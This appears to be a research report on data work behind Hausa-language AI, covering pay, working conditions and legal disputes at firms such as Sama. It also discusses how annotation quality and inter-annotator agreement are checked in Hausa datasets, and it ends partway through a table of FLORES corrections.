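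| | WageIndicator | Wilson and colleagues | Raymond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Kenya | Kenya | Egypt |
| Responses | 57 | 134 | 639 complete |
| Recruitment | through a data workers' association | through a workers' collective's messaging channel | through tasks posted on two platforms |
| Typical monthly pay | $170 for women, $200 for men | $200–300 | $59 |
| Typical working time | often over 45 hours a week | 40–60 hours a week | 12 hours a week |

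The recruitment methods could bias the results. People who join a workers' group may be unhappier with their pay, or they may be more experienced and earn more. WageIndicator's survey also took place just after Meta ended a contract with Sama, and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs as a result. The Egyptian survey reached people who were looking for small tasks on two websites, so it would have missed anyone with enough better-paid work elsewhere.

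Even so, the two larger surveys both point to a little over $1 an hour. Hausa testers and transcribers may well earn more than that, because only Hausa speakers can judge or transcribe a Hausa conversation. Labelling an image of a street requires no particular language, so a Kenyan who does it competes with people in Venezuela, India and the Philippines. To find out what the Hausa workers earn, a researcher would need their payment records and a log of all their hours, including the unpaid ones.

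### The Samasource trial

Surveys can't show whether data work makes people better off, because they don't reveal what the same people would otherwise have earned. A randomised trial in Nairobi does. It concerned Samasource, the non-profit that became Sama, and its free ten-day course in digital skills for young people from low-income areas. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, divided 1,115 eligible applicants into three groups at random:

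| Group | People | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 281 | no place on the course |
| Training only | 286 | the course, without a referral to Sama |
| Training and referral | 548 | the course and a referral for a job at Sama |

Referred applicants still had to pass Sama's interviews and checks, and about half of the third group worked there at some point. Their tasks included tagging images and classifying data.

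J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* reports that about two and a half years after enrolling, people in the referral group earned 37% more than the control group, which averaged 13,440 shillings a month. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points below the control group's 30%. The earnings gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. These averages include everyone offered a referral, even those who never worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably larger.

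Much of the increase came from working more. The referral group worked 5.7 hours a week more than the control group's 27.7, an increase of about 21%. If earnings rose by 37%, pay per hour would have risen by only about 13%. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but it suggests that the main benefit was steady work. That fits with what happened when Kenya introduced its first Covid restrictions and incomes fell in the control group but not in the referral group, whose members at Sama could continue working from home.

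After about 16 months, people who had been trained but not given a referral were earning less than the control group, perhaps because they were holding out for digital jobs. By the final survey, the men had recovered, but the women were still earning less and working fewer hours than women in the control group. A data-labelling course, in northern Nigeria or elsewhere, is therefore a poor investment unless there are jobs for its graduates.

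The trial is much stronger evidence than the surveys, although it has some weaknesses. At 16 months, the referral group was about 30% less likely than the control group to answer the survey, partly because its members were busy at work. About 85% of both groups responded to the final survey, so the later results are more reliable.

The trial also tested a different kind of job from crowdwork. Sama's entry-level workers had an employer, fixed shifts, health care and a pension, and stayed for an average of 25 months. A Hausa speaker who takes a four-hour project on Upwork has none of this, so the trial provides little evidence about whether crowdwork raises incomes.

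The trial also doesn't settle whether Sama paid fairly. Atkin and colleagues call the wage generous because it averaged $301 a month including benefits, about 2.5 times the formal minimum. But employees typically worked 22 days a month in nine-hour shifts, so it came to about $1.50 an hour. A 2023 TIME article cited pay below $2 an hour for some Sama workers on a ChatGPT project as an example of how little the industry's workers receive. The trial measured only how much the job improved on young people's alternatives in Nairobi, and a job can be a clear improvement while still earning workers a tiny part of what the client pays.

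### Why pay falls as more workers join

When Kanyugi joined Remotasks in 2020, he believed he was one of its first workers in Kenya. He earned $10 to $20 an hour and soon quit his job at CloudFactory. As more people joined, his pay fell to $2 for three hours of work, or about 67 cents an hour, and the tasks became more complicated. This is one person's recollection, and Remotasks could have cut its rates for other reasons, but one would expect pay to fall as more workers join a platform with few barriers to entry.

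More workers can reduce earnings in two ways. First, they share the same amount of work. If a client wants 1,000 hours of Hausa audio transcribed at $37 per hour of audio, 50 transcribers would earn an average of $740 each, while 500 would average $74. Second, the larger group would spend more unpaid time on tests and on waiting for tasks.

Second, the client can cut the rate. If tasks at $37 disappear within minutes, the client can try $25, then $15, until tasks start to go unfilled. Workers who refuse the lower rate lose the work to others who accept it. Workers have few ways to bargain together, since most have never met and the platform controls who can log in. Mushro describes this as monopsony, meaning that a few large buyers face many sellers and can hold down the price.

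Workers' own efficiency can have the same effect. Mushro writes that some companies set the payment per task according to what people typically earn in an hour. If transcribers learn to work twice as fast, their hourly earnings double at first, but the company may then halve the payment per task.

Hausa speakers compete for this work only with other Hausa speakers, which gives them some protection. Productive Playhouse reduces the competition further by asking for expert Hausa, written English, a laptop and a smartphone. But tens of millions of people speak Hausa, and a rate of 26 times the minimum wage is attractive. Even if only one speaker in 10,000 qualified and applied, there would be thousands of applicants. Reading sentences aloud takes less skill than testing or transcription, so pay for it would probably fall fastest if a large platform opened to everyone in Nigeria.

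### Karya's $5 minimum

Setting a minimum rate is one way to stop pay falling. Karya, a non-profit that started in Bengaluru in 2021, sells speech and other data to technology companies and research institutions. It pays the people who produce the data at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. Workers use a smartphone app, and many of them read sentences aloud in their own language, as contributors to Hausa corpora do.

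TIME followed a teacher called Chandrika, who recorded sentences in Kannada, a language of southern India. She received 2,570 rupees ($31.30) for about six hours of work over several days, roughly what she earned in a month from teaching after bus fares. She would get a 50% bonus once other people had checked her recordings. Karya also promises that if it resells workers' data, it will divide all the proceeds among them according to the hours they worked. None of the Hausa projects discussed earlier is known to offer this.

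Karya pays a high rate but does not give people a regular income, and it tells workers from the start that the job is not permanent. Each worker can earn at most $1,500 in total before making way for someone else, and few get anywhere near this limit. By 2023, Karya had paid nearly $800,000 to about 30,000 people, an average of about $27 each, or little more than five hours of work at $5 an hour.

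Karya's chief executive, Manu Chopra, told TIME that workers were easy to find but work was scarce. When more people want tasks than there are tasks to do, a platform without a minimum rate can lower its pay, but Karya has a minimum and so has to ration the hours. Its workers earn a decent sum for a short time, which may be better than earning very little for a long time, but they still don't earn much over a year.

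Karya also relied on grants, which paid the salaries of all 24 full-time staff in 2023, so clients' payments for data did not cover its full running costs. Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher and unpaid member of Karya's oversight board, argues that clients get better data partly because of what Karya pays its workers. She typically finds errors in less than 1% of the data. Karya's careful recruitment through local charities could also explain the quality, and nobody has compared the same task at two rates of pay.

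Much less is known about Karya's work in Africa. The DRK Foundation, one of its funders, reports that Karya expanded to Kenya and Ethiopia in 2024 but does not give the pay or the languages. Karya plans to license its platform to charities and government agencies, which might set different rates. It aims to reach about 2 million workers in India and Africa within three years and pay out more than $20 million. If it only just met both targets, the average worker would receive about $10, or two hours' pay at the Indian rate.

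A minimum of $5 an hour for Hausa recordings would add little to the cost of a large project. If each sentence took 15 seconds, NaijaVoices speakers worked for about 7,800 hours across all three languages. Paying them $5 an hour would have cost about $39,000. Adding Karya's 50% bonus would have raised that to about $59,000, a tenth of the project's reported cost.

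## Working conditions in interviews, testimony and legal records

Outsourcing firms have hired Hausa speakers to moderate social media from Nairobi, on worse terms than a recruiter has offered for similar work in Dublin. Content moderators review posts and remove those that break a platform's rules. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2026) that these decisions also become training data for automatic filters, so moderation is a form of data work. Most of the testimony, contracts and court rulings on African data work concern moderation in Kenya, and far fewer concern people who record or transcribe Hausa.

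### Hausa moderators

*Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers* (Suleiman and El-Usman, 2023) draws on a conversation with moderators in Kenya. They write that people, particularly speakers of languages such as Hausa and Zulu, typically came to the job through advertisements for call-centre agents. Moderators at first had 70 seconds, and later only 50, to read an item, find any violation and label it, however long the item was. Over eight hours without a break, that raises the workload from about 410 items to 576. Hausa and Zulu moderators were also among those most affected when Sama closed its moderation operation in January 2023.

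This is an opinion article, and Suleiman and El-Usman don't say how many moderators they spoke to or whether any of them worked in Hausa. But a job advertisement confirms that a second firm wanted Hausa moderators in Nairobi. Great Kenyan Jobs' *Career Opportunities at Majorel Kenya*, from July 2022, openly calls the job content moderation, so not every advertisement was misleading. Applicants had to send a passport, which suggests that Majorel expected some of them to come from abroad. Jobijoba's *Hausa expert- content moderator*, from 2025, describes a similar job in Ireland:

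| | Majorel, Nairobi | Cpl, Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | full-time, length not given | full-time, permanent |
| Hours | shifts and weekends | fixed day or evening shift |
| Benefits | a "modern and multinational working environment" | private healthcare, pension contribution, 25 days' leave, wellness programme |
| Warning about content | none | applicants must be confident with "sensitive content" |

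Neither advertisement states the pay. The Dublin job requires the right to work in Ireland, which rules out most Hausa speakers. The Dublin advertisement's warning is vague, but it is only one sentence long, so Majorel could easily have included one too.

Other companies recruit Hausa speakers to work from home. TELUS has advertised on The Muse, a job site, for freelance internet assessors who have lived in Nigeria for the past five years. They must pass a Hausa test and provide their own phone, computer and internet connection, and their hours depend on how many tasks are available.

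### Contracts recovered under European law

Some moderators never received copies of the contracts they had signed. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five former workers request copies under the EU's GDPR. Three had worked in Kenya for Teleperformance, the French company that absorbed Majorel. The other two had worked for Sama. The paper lists these two under Nigeria, but their secrecy agreements name Sama's Kenyan companies, so they were probably Nigerians who had worked in Nairobi.

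The researchers argued that the GDPR applied because Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama had an office in the Netherlands. Each worker first asked the company to confirm that it held data about them, then requested specific documents and sent up to three reminders. Both companies initially replied that Kenyan law governed the matter. Teleperformance also gave one worker a broken link and directed all three to a website for their payslips, but two could no longer log in.

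The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Four of the five workers obtained a contract or appointment letter, and the two Sama workers also obtained their non-disclosure agreements. The companies released these documents without a ruling from a court or regulator, so another firm could still dispute whether the GDPR covers workers in Africa.

The documents leave out much of what an applicant would want to know. Teleperformance told one moderator that the job was only to translate text, then hired them as a "Swahili customer representative". Sama's description of another moderator's duties calls for close knowledge of the region's politics and society, but doesn't mention traumatic material or use the term "content moderation".

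Teleperformance's contracts set a week of 45 to 48 hours and allowed supervisors to require more. Sama expected staff to work at "such other times as may be necessary" without extra pay. One worker at Sama had two one-year renewals, then a one-week renewal, then a three-month extension. Moderators on contracts as short as a week have a strong reason not to complain, because they could soon lose their jobs.

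Sama's secrecy agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, which could include working hours and performance standards. They remained in force for five years after a worker left and let Sama seek a court order as well as damages. Under those terms, a moderator who lost her job in January 2023 would have risked a lawsuit until 2028 for describing her shifts to a journalist. Many workers have spoken anyway, including all five in the audit.

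These documents are stronger evidence than recollections because the employers supplied them. The contracts prove that Sama renewed someone's job for a week at least once, but there are too few to establish how often it did so. The five workers had already criticised their employers in public, so their cases may be worse than average.

### The worker-led map

Pidoux and colleagues tried to measure the whole industry. Their team, made up of academics, the data-rights group PersonalData.IO and the African Content Moderators Union, searched company websites for outsourcing firms that do data work for AI. Union members knew which firms had changed their names and which described data work as "call centre services". The team identified 17 major firms, ten of which currently operate in Africa, across 43 of the continent's 55 countries.

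People may not label data in all 43 countries, because many of the firms also sell call-centre and other office services, and a firm's website may not list what each office does. The map also leaves out crowdwork platforms such as Upwork and Remotasks. Pidoux and colleagues write that the firms mainly serve North American and European clients, but they had client information for only seven firms, and some of the named clients are African companies.

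One of the 17 firms, Sigma AI, relies on remote workers. It has advertised on Jobgether for native Hausa speakers with good English to rate online content and help label data.

The union also circulated a questionnaire, which 81 people answered. Of the 63 who gave the length of their contract, 15 had contracts of under three months and seven had no contract. Fourteen of the 15 had worked for Sama. Among the 63 who reported problems, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up, 47 mentioned sudden termination and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements.

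Of the 81 respondents, nearly all were moderators in Kenya and 67 were unemployed. People who have lost their jobs may describe their employer more harshly, and those still employed may be afraid to answer. The survey and the contracts agree about Sama's short contract renewals, but they are not fully independent because union officers helped run both studies.

### Platform work and automated scoring

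For *Labour Market Segmentation and the Experiences of Web-Based Platform Workers in Nigeria* (2026), Ajonbadi, Adekoya and colleagues interviewed 23 people who find work online, a broader group than data workers. The interviewees described insecure incomes, but also meaningful work and new opportunities. The researchers use the term "algorithmic segmentation" for the way platforms' systems, workers' reputations and local infrastructure give some people better access to work than others.

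Someone with many good ratings, for example, may get more tasks and so more good ratings, while a newcomer with frequent power cuts falls behind. Interviews are a good way to find a process like this but a much less reliable way to forecast, so the study's expectation that the number of Nigerian platform workers will rise needs other evidence.

*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for GIZ, Germany's development agency, covers Africa and Asia. It draws on published research and consultations with workers, organisers, journalists and researchers. It describes very short contracts, a lack of written terms, and software that records keystrokes, errors and output in real time. Some of this overlaps with the studies above, so the report is only partly independent confirmation of their findings.

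The contracts show why scoring causes anxiety. Sama and Teleperformance offered bonuses of up to 20% of gross salary for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify, and workers told Tighanimine and colleagues that they never saw their scores. One moderator received a rating of zero and a pay rise of 1,400 shillings (about $11) in the same annual review. Neither GIZ nor Ajonbadi and colleagues measure how often software misjudges a worker.

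Platform workers can also lose access suddenly. According to Tighanimine and colleagues, Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them. Workers in this position can lose unpaid earnings and the ratings that brought in tasks, and then have to start again on another platform.

### Sama, from social enterprise to liquidation

Leila Janah founded Samasource in 2008 to give workers a first step out of poverty. They would learn skills, ideally leave for better jobs within two years, and make room for others. Donors liked the idea. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, reports that the Rockefeller Foundation gave Samasource about $1.6 million for its work in Kenya between 2009 and 2015.

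Meta became a client of Sama in 2017, when about 1,500 people in Kenya began labelling data for it, according to Criddle and Murgia (2023). In 2019, Sama also started moderating Facebook from Nairobi. Data Workers' Inquiry (2024), a project in which data workers research their own industry, lists Nigeria among the nine countries where Sama mainly recruited.

That same year Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, led an attempt to form a union, and Sama dismissed him. Sama says Motaung bullied and coerced colleagues. According to Vota, Sama wrote in the dismissal letter that he had put the company's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Motaung sued Sama and Meta in 2022.

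In January 2023, TIME reported pay below $2 an hour on an OpenAI project that Sama had dropped almost a year earlier. Sama announced the same month that it would leave moderation. Criddle and Murgia report that about 200 people lost their jobs and several employees were left without work permits, while New Internationalist gives a figure of 270 moderators.

In March 2023, 184 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, saying that they had lost their jobs for organising a union and that Majorel, which took over the work, had then blacklisted them (Obulutsa, Ross and Potter, 2023, *Kenya*). Settlement talks failed that October. Graphic Online's *Facebook facing lawsuits in Ghana over impact of extreme content on moderators* reports that doctors later diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 moderators. The diagnoses are strong evidence of harm, but they don't show how common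 the disorder is among moderators in general, because the people examined had brought claims.

Sama then concentrated on data labelling. It had invited Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, to assess it in 2023. According to Tighanimine and colleagues, Sama at first met none of Fairwork's standards, then scored 5 out of 10 after making 24 policy changes. Its score fell to 3 at the follow-up assessment.

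In early 2026 journalists reported that Sama's staff were labelling private footage from Meta's smart glasses. HapaKenya (2026) lists bathroom visits, bank cards and pornography among what workers saw. Meta ended the contract and said Sama did not meet its standards. On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, Sama said its teams received living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners.

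Sama was liquidating by November, according to a letter to its creditors reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Lawsuits are at best part of the explanation, because seven months earlier Sama had lost a contract that employed more than 1,000 people.

The liquidation could leave the moderators with little to collect from Sama even if they win, because they would compete with its other creditors. This makes Meta's liability more important. Tech-ish reports that in February 2026 the court again postponed a ruling in the 184 moderators' case. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings. That is about $28 million, or more than $900,000 each.

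### Accountability or lost jobs

Vota once promoted this kind of outsourcing and now argues that its funders ignored the danger of relying on one client. The randomised trial in Nairobi found that Sama's jobs raised incomes. But its participants left Sama one at a time while the firm was hiring, so the trial did not test what happens when 1,108 people with similar skills look for work in the same month. ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* describes Kenya's AI outsourcing sector as heavily dependent on a few large US clients.

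Critics can also argue that the lawsuits drive work to less visible places. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) and the Guardian found that Meta had moved the moderation to Teleperformance in Accra, Ghana, and kept the location secret. About 150 people work there, in conditions said to be worse than in Kenya in almost every way, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. It is unclear whether any of them handle Hausa posts, although many people in Accra speak the language.

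Sama's reliance on one client is a better explanation for the 1,108 lost jobs than the lawsuits, and it would have been dangerous even if nobody had sued. The lawsuits concerned moderation, which Sama gave up in 2023. Meta kept the labelling contract for three more years and left soon after the reports about its customers' private footage.

The losses were still serious, since people who move from Sama to freelance platforms will probably give up their health care and pensions. But several protections missing from the contracts, such as an honest job description and a copy of the agreement, would have cost very little, so moderators should not have had to choose between them and a job.

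### Suing a foreign client

Meta has argued that Kenyan courts cannot hear cases against it because it is not registered in Kenya. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected its attempt to stop the two labour cases. Conflict of Laws, a legal blog, quotes the judges as finding it "proper and within the jurisdiction" of Kenya's labour court to intervene. The ruling allows the cases to go to trial, but the judges did not decide whether Meta employed the moderators or owes them anything. A judge has also found that Meta was not in contempt of court, as DW's *Kenya* reports.

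A separate case concerns hate speech on Facebook during Ethiopia's civil war. Meta argued that users had agreed to bring disputes in the United States. According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), Kenya's High Court refused to strike out the petition because a centre in Nairobi was reviewing Facebook content when the petitioners filed it.

That reasoning would hardly help a Hausa transcriber who works at home in Kano for a foreign platform with no office in Nigeria. The transcriber would need another link between the company and Nigeria. Platform terms also often send disputes to foreign courts or private arbitration, and even a worker who won in Nigeria might have to enforce the judgment abroad.

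Kenya's government may also make such cases harder to bring. Gathimba argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre describes a petition by 35 tech workers against a bill that they say protects foreign investors at workers' expense. The petitioners say the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits.

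### Employee or contractor

Most labour rights in Kenya and Nigeria depend on being an employee. Kenya's Employment Act of 2007 requires a written contract for jobs that last three months or more. Section 40 requires employers who make staff redundant to give notice and to pay severance of at least 15 days' wages for each completed year of service. A worker who stayed 25 months, the average for Sama's entry-level staff, would be due only about 30 days' wages.

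Nigeria's Labour Act covers manual and clerical workers but excludes administrative, technical and professional staff, so it might cover an employed Hausa transcriber but not a linguist. Employers must give covered workers written terms within three months. The Employee's Compensation Act of 2010 covers more occupations and recognises mental stress caused by work, so it could matter to a Hausa moderator employed in Nigeria.

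Freelancers generally get none of this. They can ask a court to ignore the word "contractor" and look at who controls the work. A transcriber could cite compulsory guidelines, automated monitoring and penalties for refusing tasks, while the platform would cite her freedom to choose her hours and work for competitors. In 2018 Nigeria's National Industrial Court dismissed ride-hailing drivers' claim to be employees, largely for lack of evidence. A data worker with no copy of her terms would face the same difficulty.

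International rules could make this distinction less important. In June 2025 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, agreed to prepare a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final discussion for its June 2026 conference. The draft covered platform workers however they were classified in their contracts, and included provisions on automated systems and account suspensions. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so adoption alone would not give a freelancer in Kano any new rights.

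### Workers' organisations

About 150 workers voted to form the African Content Moderators Union at a meeting in Nairobi in May 2023. Its members have worked for Sama, Majorel and other outsourcing firms. The union has supported lawsuits and produced much of the evidence in this section. Members also wrote step-by-step guides so that others could request their own contracts. The union is not known to have a collective agreement with any outsourcing firm.

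Kauna Malgwi, who worked as a Facebook moderator at Sama, later led the union's Nigerian chapter. In May 2023 she joined a day-long sit-in outside the company's Nairobi offices over unpaid salaries, and New Internationalist reports that the protesters went home with nothing. Tighanimine and colleagues partly blame short contracts for the limited success of organising. They add that outsourcing firms have less to fear from bad publicity than the technology companies that hire them.

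The Data Labelers Association, which helped run one of the pay surveys, also represents Kenyan data workers, including those who work through platforms. Organising Hausa freelancers would be harder, because they don't share an office and an employer as the moderators in Nairobi did. Someone who spends one hour recording speech for a corpus also has little reason to join a union.

### Moderation and Hausa recording

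Recording Hausa sentences is very different from moderation because reviewers can remove upsetting prompts before contributors see them, and most contributors finish within a few hours. Transcribing other people's speech carries more risk. *AfriSwitch* reports that its transcribers had flexible hours and no exposure to harmful or sensitive material, but its audio came from public videos and podcasts. Private recordings can be much worse, and HapaKenya lists conversations about crime and violence among the smart-glasses material.

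Some Hausa labelling for research is closer to moderation. For *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hateful and abusive tweets in African languages, trained native speakers classified Hausa posts and marked the words that made them offensive. Facebook moderators make much the same judgement, although a research project has less reason to impose a 50-second limit.

*AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset, describes better terms. Its annotators had contracts that stated their pay and the purpose of the work, and they could skip unsuitable documents without penalty. This is the organisers' own account, but the paper also thanks three Hausa contributors by name (Ruqayya Nasir Iro, Maryam Abubakar and Muhammad Abubakar Yaro), so they can show a future employer what they worked on. Sama's secrecy agreements could have prevented its moderators from doing this for five years.

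## Checking the labels

Native speakers who reviewed half of a widely used Hausa translation test changed 63% of its sentences, although the test had already passed quality control. Labels can also differ without anyone being careless, because two competent Hausa speakers may spell a word or understand a tweet differently. Developers therefore need to know how people checked a dataset and how often they agreed.

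### Ways of catching errors

Most speech projects rely on a second listener to check each recording. The listener can catch noise and missing words but may well overlook a letter in the prompt that is missing its hook, such as "d" typed for "ɗ".

Projects can also hide test items with known answers among a worker's ordinary tasks. If someone labels 18 of 20 hidden tweets correctly, about 90% of their other labels are probably right, but with only 20 items the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The method also needs items with one clear answer. If the answer key accepts only *makaroni*, a transcriber who writes *macaroni* fails that item.

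A third method is majority vote, in which several people label the same item and the most common label is kept. Voting removes careless mistakes, but it can also overrule the one person who understood a regional expression. For example, *AfriHate* points out that *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

Expert review can settle such cases. Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues (2022) combined it with voting in *NaijaSenti* to label Hausa tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Three native speakers labelled each tweet. If two chose positive and one chose neutral, the tweet counted as positive, but if two chose positive and one chose negative, an independent annotator decided. When all three disagreed, the team discarded the tweet. Discarding these tweets makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes some of the tweets that people find hardest to judge,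 so the dataset is easier to classify than Hausa tweets in general.

### What checks on speech have found

Most of the published figures for speech come from languages other than Hausa. In WAXAL, reviewers rejected 5.1% of audio segments, and a second person checked over 30% of the transcripts. Diack and colleagues report that the two people differed on an average of 4.8% of characters. Both figures cover the 19 speech-recognition languages, which do not include Hausa.

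A 4.8% difference in characters can mean a much larger difference in words. If the differences fell at random in five-letter words, about 22% of the words would contain at least one. In practice the differences probably cluster, so the share would be lower. Even so, a recogniser that exactly matched one transcriber's text would have a noticeable error rate when scored against the other's.

Rejection rates vary widely between projects. *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026), which covers Kikuyu, Somali, Fulani and other African languages but not Hausa, had three people review every recording. They approved 78–86%, so their rejection rate was roughly three to four times that of WAXAL's reviewers. Background noise accounted for 42% of rejections and mispronunciation for 31%. In *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a collection in five languages spoken in Kenya, 51% of rejections were in the general category of poor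 recording quality. A high rejection rate may mean bad recordings or strict reviewers, and projects that use different categories are hard to compare. *AfriVoices-KE* recommends standardised rejection categories as one way to avoid losing data unnecessarily.

For NaijaVoices, reviewers listened to a random sample of recordings from each facilitator's speakers, but Emezue and colleagues don't give the sample size. The size matters because, if 5% of a facilitator's recordings were faulty, a sample of 20 would contain no faulty recordings about 36% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time for a sample of 60. Two reviewers also checked the written sentences before anyone recorded them, so this check could not show whether the speakers read them correctly. Imam and colleagues describe it as double human review of the transcriptions.

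The automatic noise score is even less help with this, because a mostly silent clip can get the top score. Someone who paused for five seconds and then read half the sentence could score better than someone who read all of it next to a fan. A length check would catch some of these clips. The Thiomi project flags recordings shorter than 1.5 seconds or longer than 12, a rule that would have caught the 0.06-second and 22-minute Hausa clips in NaijaVoices.

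Meta's quality checks for *Omnilingual ASR* separated minor errors from critical ones. The most frequent problems in the transcripts were inconsistent spelling and text that did not match the speech. Mismatches are more serious, but they are fairly easy to fix early because they usually come from pairing a recording with the wrong file. Inconsistent spelling is harder to fix because somebody has to decide which spelling is right.

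Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026), in *From Speech to Text Corpora*, used a Hausa speech recogniser to transcribe YouTube videos and asked native speakers to rate the transcripts of 50 randomly chosen segments from 0 to 100. The average score was 57.4, and 60% of the segments scored at least 60, which the researchers counted as acceptable. With only 50 segments, the true share of acceptable segments could be from about 45% to 75%. The raters also gave a single score for meaning and wording combined, so a 60 could mean several misspellings or one serious misunderstanding.

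### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent workers give the same label or transcript to the same item. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but this can mislead when one label is much more common than the others.

Suppose two people, A and B, each label 100 Hausa tweets. The numbers are invented, but the mix of labels is close to that in NaijaSenti.

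| | B: positive | B: negative | B: neutral | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive | 24 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| A: negative | 2 | 24 | 4 | 30 |
| A: neutral | 4 | 4 | 32 | 40 |
| Total for B | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 24 + 24 + 32 = 80 tweets, or 80%. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, here 0.80. Pe is the agreement they would reach if each assigned labels at random but kept the same totals. For each label, multiply A's share by B's share, then add up the results:

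Pe = (0.30 × 0.30) + (0.30 × 0.30) + (0.40 × 0.40) = 0.34

κ = (0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Now suppose that the same people label 100 posts from a Hausa news account, most of which are neutral:

| | B: positive | B: negative | B: neutral | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| A: negative | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
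| A: neutral | 5 | 5 | 78 | 88 |
| Total for B | 6 | 6 | 88 | 100 |

They still agree on 80%, but Pe rises to 0.782 and kappa falls to 0.08. The low score is justified, because A called six posts positive and B agreed on only one of them. Someone who marked every post neutral without reading it would agree with A 88% of the time.

Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more people. Some Hausa datasets use a different version, free-marginal kappa, which ignores how common each label is and sets Pe at 1 divided by the number of labels. *AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) uses it because an uneven mix of labels can make Fleiss' kappa low even when people agree on most items. The drawback is that, with three labels, the news posts and the ordinary tweets above would both score 0.70, even though A and B rarely agreed on which news posts were positive or negative.

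### Agreement on Hausa labels

| Dataset | What people labelled | Measure | Hausa score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaSenti, five labels | sentiment of tweets | Fleiss | 0.487 |
| NaijaSenti, three labels | sentiment of tweets | Fleiss | 0.607 |
| AfriSenti | sentiment of tweets, taken from NaijaSenti | free-marginal | 0.66 |
| AfriHate | hateful, abusive or neutral tweets | free-marginal | 0.75 |
| *HausaMovieReview* (2025) | sentiment of film reviews | Fleiss | 0.865 |

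NaijaSenti's annotators agreed poorly in two practice rounds of 100 tweets, so the team simplified the guidelines. In the full dataset, annotators agreed fairly well on positive tweets (0.626) but poorly on tweets that mixed praise and criticism (0.297). Agreement was higher with only three labels (positive, negative and neutral), partly because the team changed the data. It dropped tweets that lacked at least two positive, negative or neutral labels. If two people had chosen positive and the third had chosen "mixed", it also changed the third label to positive, which automatically raises agreement.

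AfriSenti's score of 0.66 means that pairs of annotators agreed about 77% of the time, and AfriHate's 0.75 means they agreed about 83% of the time. These are respectable figures for subjective judgements. But *AfriHate* partly attributes its Hausa score to an earlier step, in which annotators selected tweets likely to be hateful or abusive. Only 343 of the 6,644 Hausa tweets were labelled as hate, so annotators could have disagreed about most of those and still got a high overall score.

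The score for *HausaMovieReview* is the highest, but there is something odd about it. Annotators 1 and 2 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, which implies that they disagreed on about 590 of the 5,000 reviews. Yet their totals are almost identical:

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1,165 | 996 | 2,839 |
| Annotator 2 | 1,165 | 995 | 2,840 |
| Annotator 3 | 1,165 | 995 | 2,840 |

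Hundreds of disagreements would have had to cancel out almost exactly, which is very unlikely if three people worked independently. The published totals may be wrong. Until someone recalculates them from the individual labels, the agreement score of 0.865 is weak evidence that Hausa speakers agree more about film reviews than about tweets.

Some projects publish the minimum annotator agreement they accepted instead of the actual score. *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024) has 4,467 Hausa tweets and required at least 60% agreement between its three annotators, apparently measured by Fleiss' kappa. If so, NaijaSenti would have narrowly met that minimum with three labels and missed it with five.

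NaijaSenti and AfriHate each had only three Hausa annotators. High agreement among three trained people is weak evidence of what Hausa speakers in general would say, particularly if the three have similar backgrounds. AfriSenti and AfriHate released the individual labels so that others could study disagreements. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) uses such labels to group annotators by how often they agree, instead of reducing each item to one answer, but with only three Hausa annotators, a group may be a single person.

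### Correcting the Hausa part of FLORES

Developers test translation software with FLORES, a collection of English Wikipedia sentences that translators put into many languages. Its original quality control required evaluators to score a 20% sample of each language, with a pass mark of 90 out of 100. For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) later asked native speakers to review both public halves of the Hausa set.

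| | Development half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 997 | 1,012 |
| Sentences corrected | 632 (63.4%) | 70 (6.9%) |
| Edits | 3,107 | 711 |
| Edits per corrected sentence | 4.9 | 10.2 |

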